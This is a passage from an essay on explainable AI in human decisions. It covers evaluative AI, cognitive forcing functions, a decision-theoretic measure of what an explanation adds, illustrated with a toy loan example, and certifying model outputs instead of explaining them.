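If explanations mainly persuade people to accept a recommendation, one remedy is to remove the recommendation. Tim Miller, who wrote the survey of everyday explanation, proposed this in 2023 and called it "evaluative AI". The decision-maker considers the options, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. A loan officer inclined to approve an application could ask what supports approval and what counts against it, without first seeing a score.

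The experiment by Bansal and colleagues included a partial test. Some participants saw the words that supported the AI's answer, and others also saw the words that supported the alternative. Showing both sides made no significant difference to accuracy. A third version, which showed both sides only when the AI had low confidence, made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

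The similar comparison by Palod and colleagues was inconclusive. Neither experiment tested Miller's full proposal, because participants still saw the AI's answer.

The strongest objection to evaluative AI is that it withholds the model's recommendation. If a model is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor would do better to follow its recommendations unless the evidence raised the doctor's accuracy above the model's. The experiments so far give little reason to expect such a large gain. Bansal and colleagues, who suggest a similar design, also point out that people would lose some of the speed they gain from a recommendation.

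The proposal makes more sense where the model is no more accurate than the person, or where the person knows things that the model doesn't. It may also suit decisions that a person must make for legal or moral reasons. Even then, the evidence has to be faithful, because a list of arguments for each option can mislead as much as a one-sided explanation if the arguments have nothing to do with the data.

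### Making people think first

A less drastic remedy is to keep the recommendation but make people think before they use it. The software might require users to make an initial decision themselves, or it might delay the AI's answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues tested these measures and found that they reduced over-reliance, but that people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company that wants people to use its software voluntarily.

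Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't prevent people from changing a right answer to a wrong one either. All the participants in the bird experiment had to answer first, but experts who had been right still gave up their answer 71% of the time when the AI was wrong and three matching pictures supported the AI's answer.

The extra time may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a routine purchase. If the AI is much more accurate than its users, making them more sceptical will often do harm. The software could ask for an initial decision only when the AI has low confidence, but this would miss the AI's high-confidence mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found such mistakes hard to address with their own confidence-based version.

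### Measuring what an explanation adds

Jessica Hullman and her co-authors start from a different question. Before asking whether people use an explanation well, they ask how much it could improve a particular decision if people used it perfectly. Decision theory gives a simple measure of this:

value of an explanation = best expected result with it − best expected result without it

The toy loan model adds a surcharge for the combination of low income and high debt, and the second lender's model does not. Suppose a loan officer thinks the two models are equally likely to be in use. A refused applicant with a low income and high debt asks whether clearing the debt would be enough for approval. The answer is yes under the toy model and no under the second lender's model. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0.

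| What the officer sees | Best expected result | Value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.5 | – |
| SHAP chart, "low income 35, high debt 25" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, "without the high debt, the score would be 30" | 1 | 0.5 |

The chart has no value for this question because it is identical for both models. The counterfactual has a potential value of 0.5, but real officers may not achieve all of it. If officers who saw it answered correctly 80% of the time, and those who didn't 50%, its actual value would be 0.3. The gap between potential and actual value would be a reason to improve the wording or the training.

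The same approach can explain why benefits are often small. An explanation calculated from a model and a loan application adds no facts about the applicant to those in the application. Someone who already made perfect use of the application would predict repayment no better with the explanation. Real loan officers miss things, so an explanation can still help by drawing attention to them, but it has to do this better than the risk score alone.

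The fraud experiment comes close to measuring actual value, because the researchers measured decision quality in money and compared explanations with the score alone. They found no improvement, but they didn't estimate how well an ideal analyst could have done with the explanations. It is therefore unclear whether the charts contained nothing useful or the analysts failed to use what was there.

This approach requires someone to put a price on each kind of error, and organisations may lack the information to do so. A bank and its customers, for example, may disagree about the cost of refusing a good applicant. The merchant's prices were partly estimates, although Amarasinghe and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend on the exact figures. Any measure of decision quality has to weigh the errors somehow, and stating the prices at least lets other people challenge them.

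### Checking the outputs instead

Some researchers would give up on explaining black boxes to their users. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, proposes that experts test and certify a model's outputs against established knowledge and real results. People could then rely on a model because it had performed well, much as doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. The researchers still consider explanation methods useful for finding faults during development.

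The experiments give this proposal some support. Clinicians who saw heatmaps did not recover from biased advice, so testing the model on patients of different ages before release would have been better protection. Testing is also more realistic than expecting every busy clinician to find the fault alone.

But certification concerns a model's general performance, and a decision-maker has to judge a single case. A model that is right for 95% of patients may be wrong for a particular patient, perhaps because the records lack something the doctor knows. A refused loan applicant also couldn't learn from a certificate which debt figure to check or what to change before applying again.
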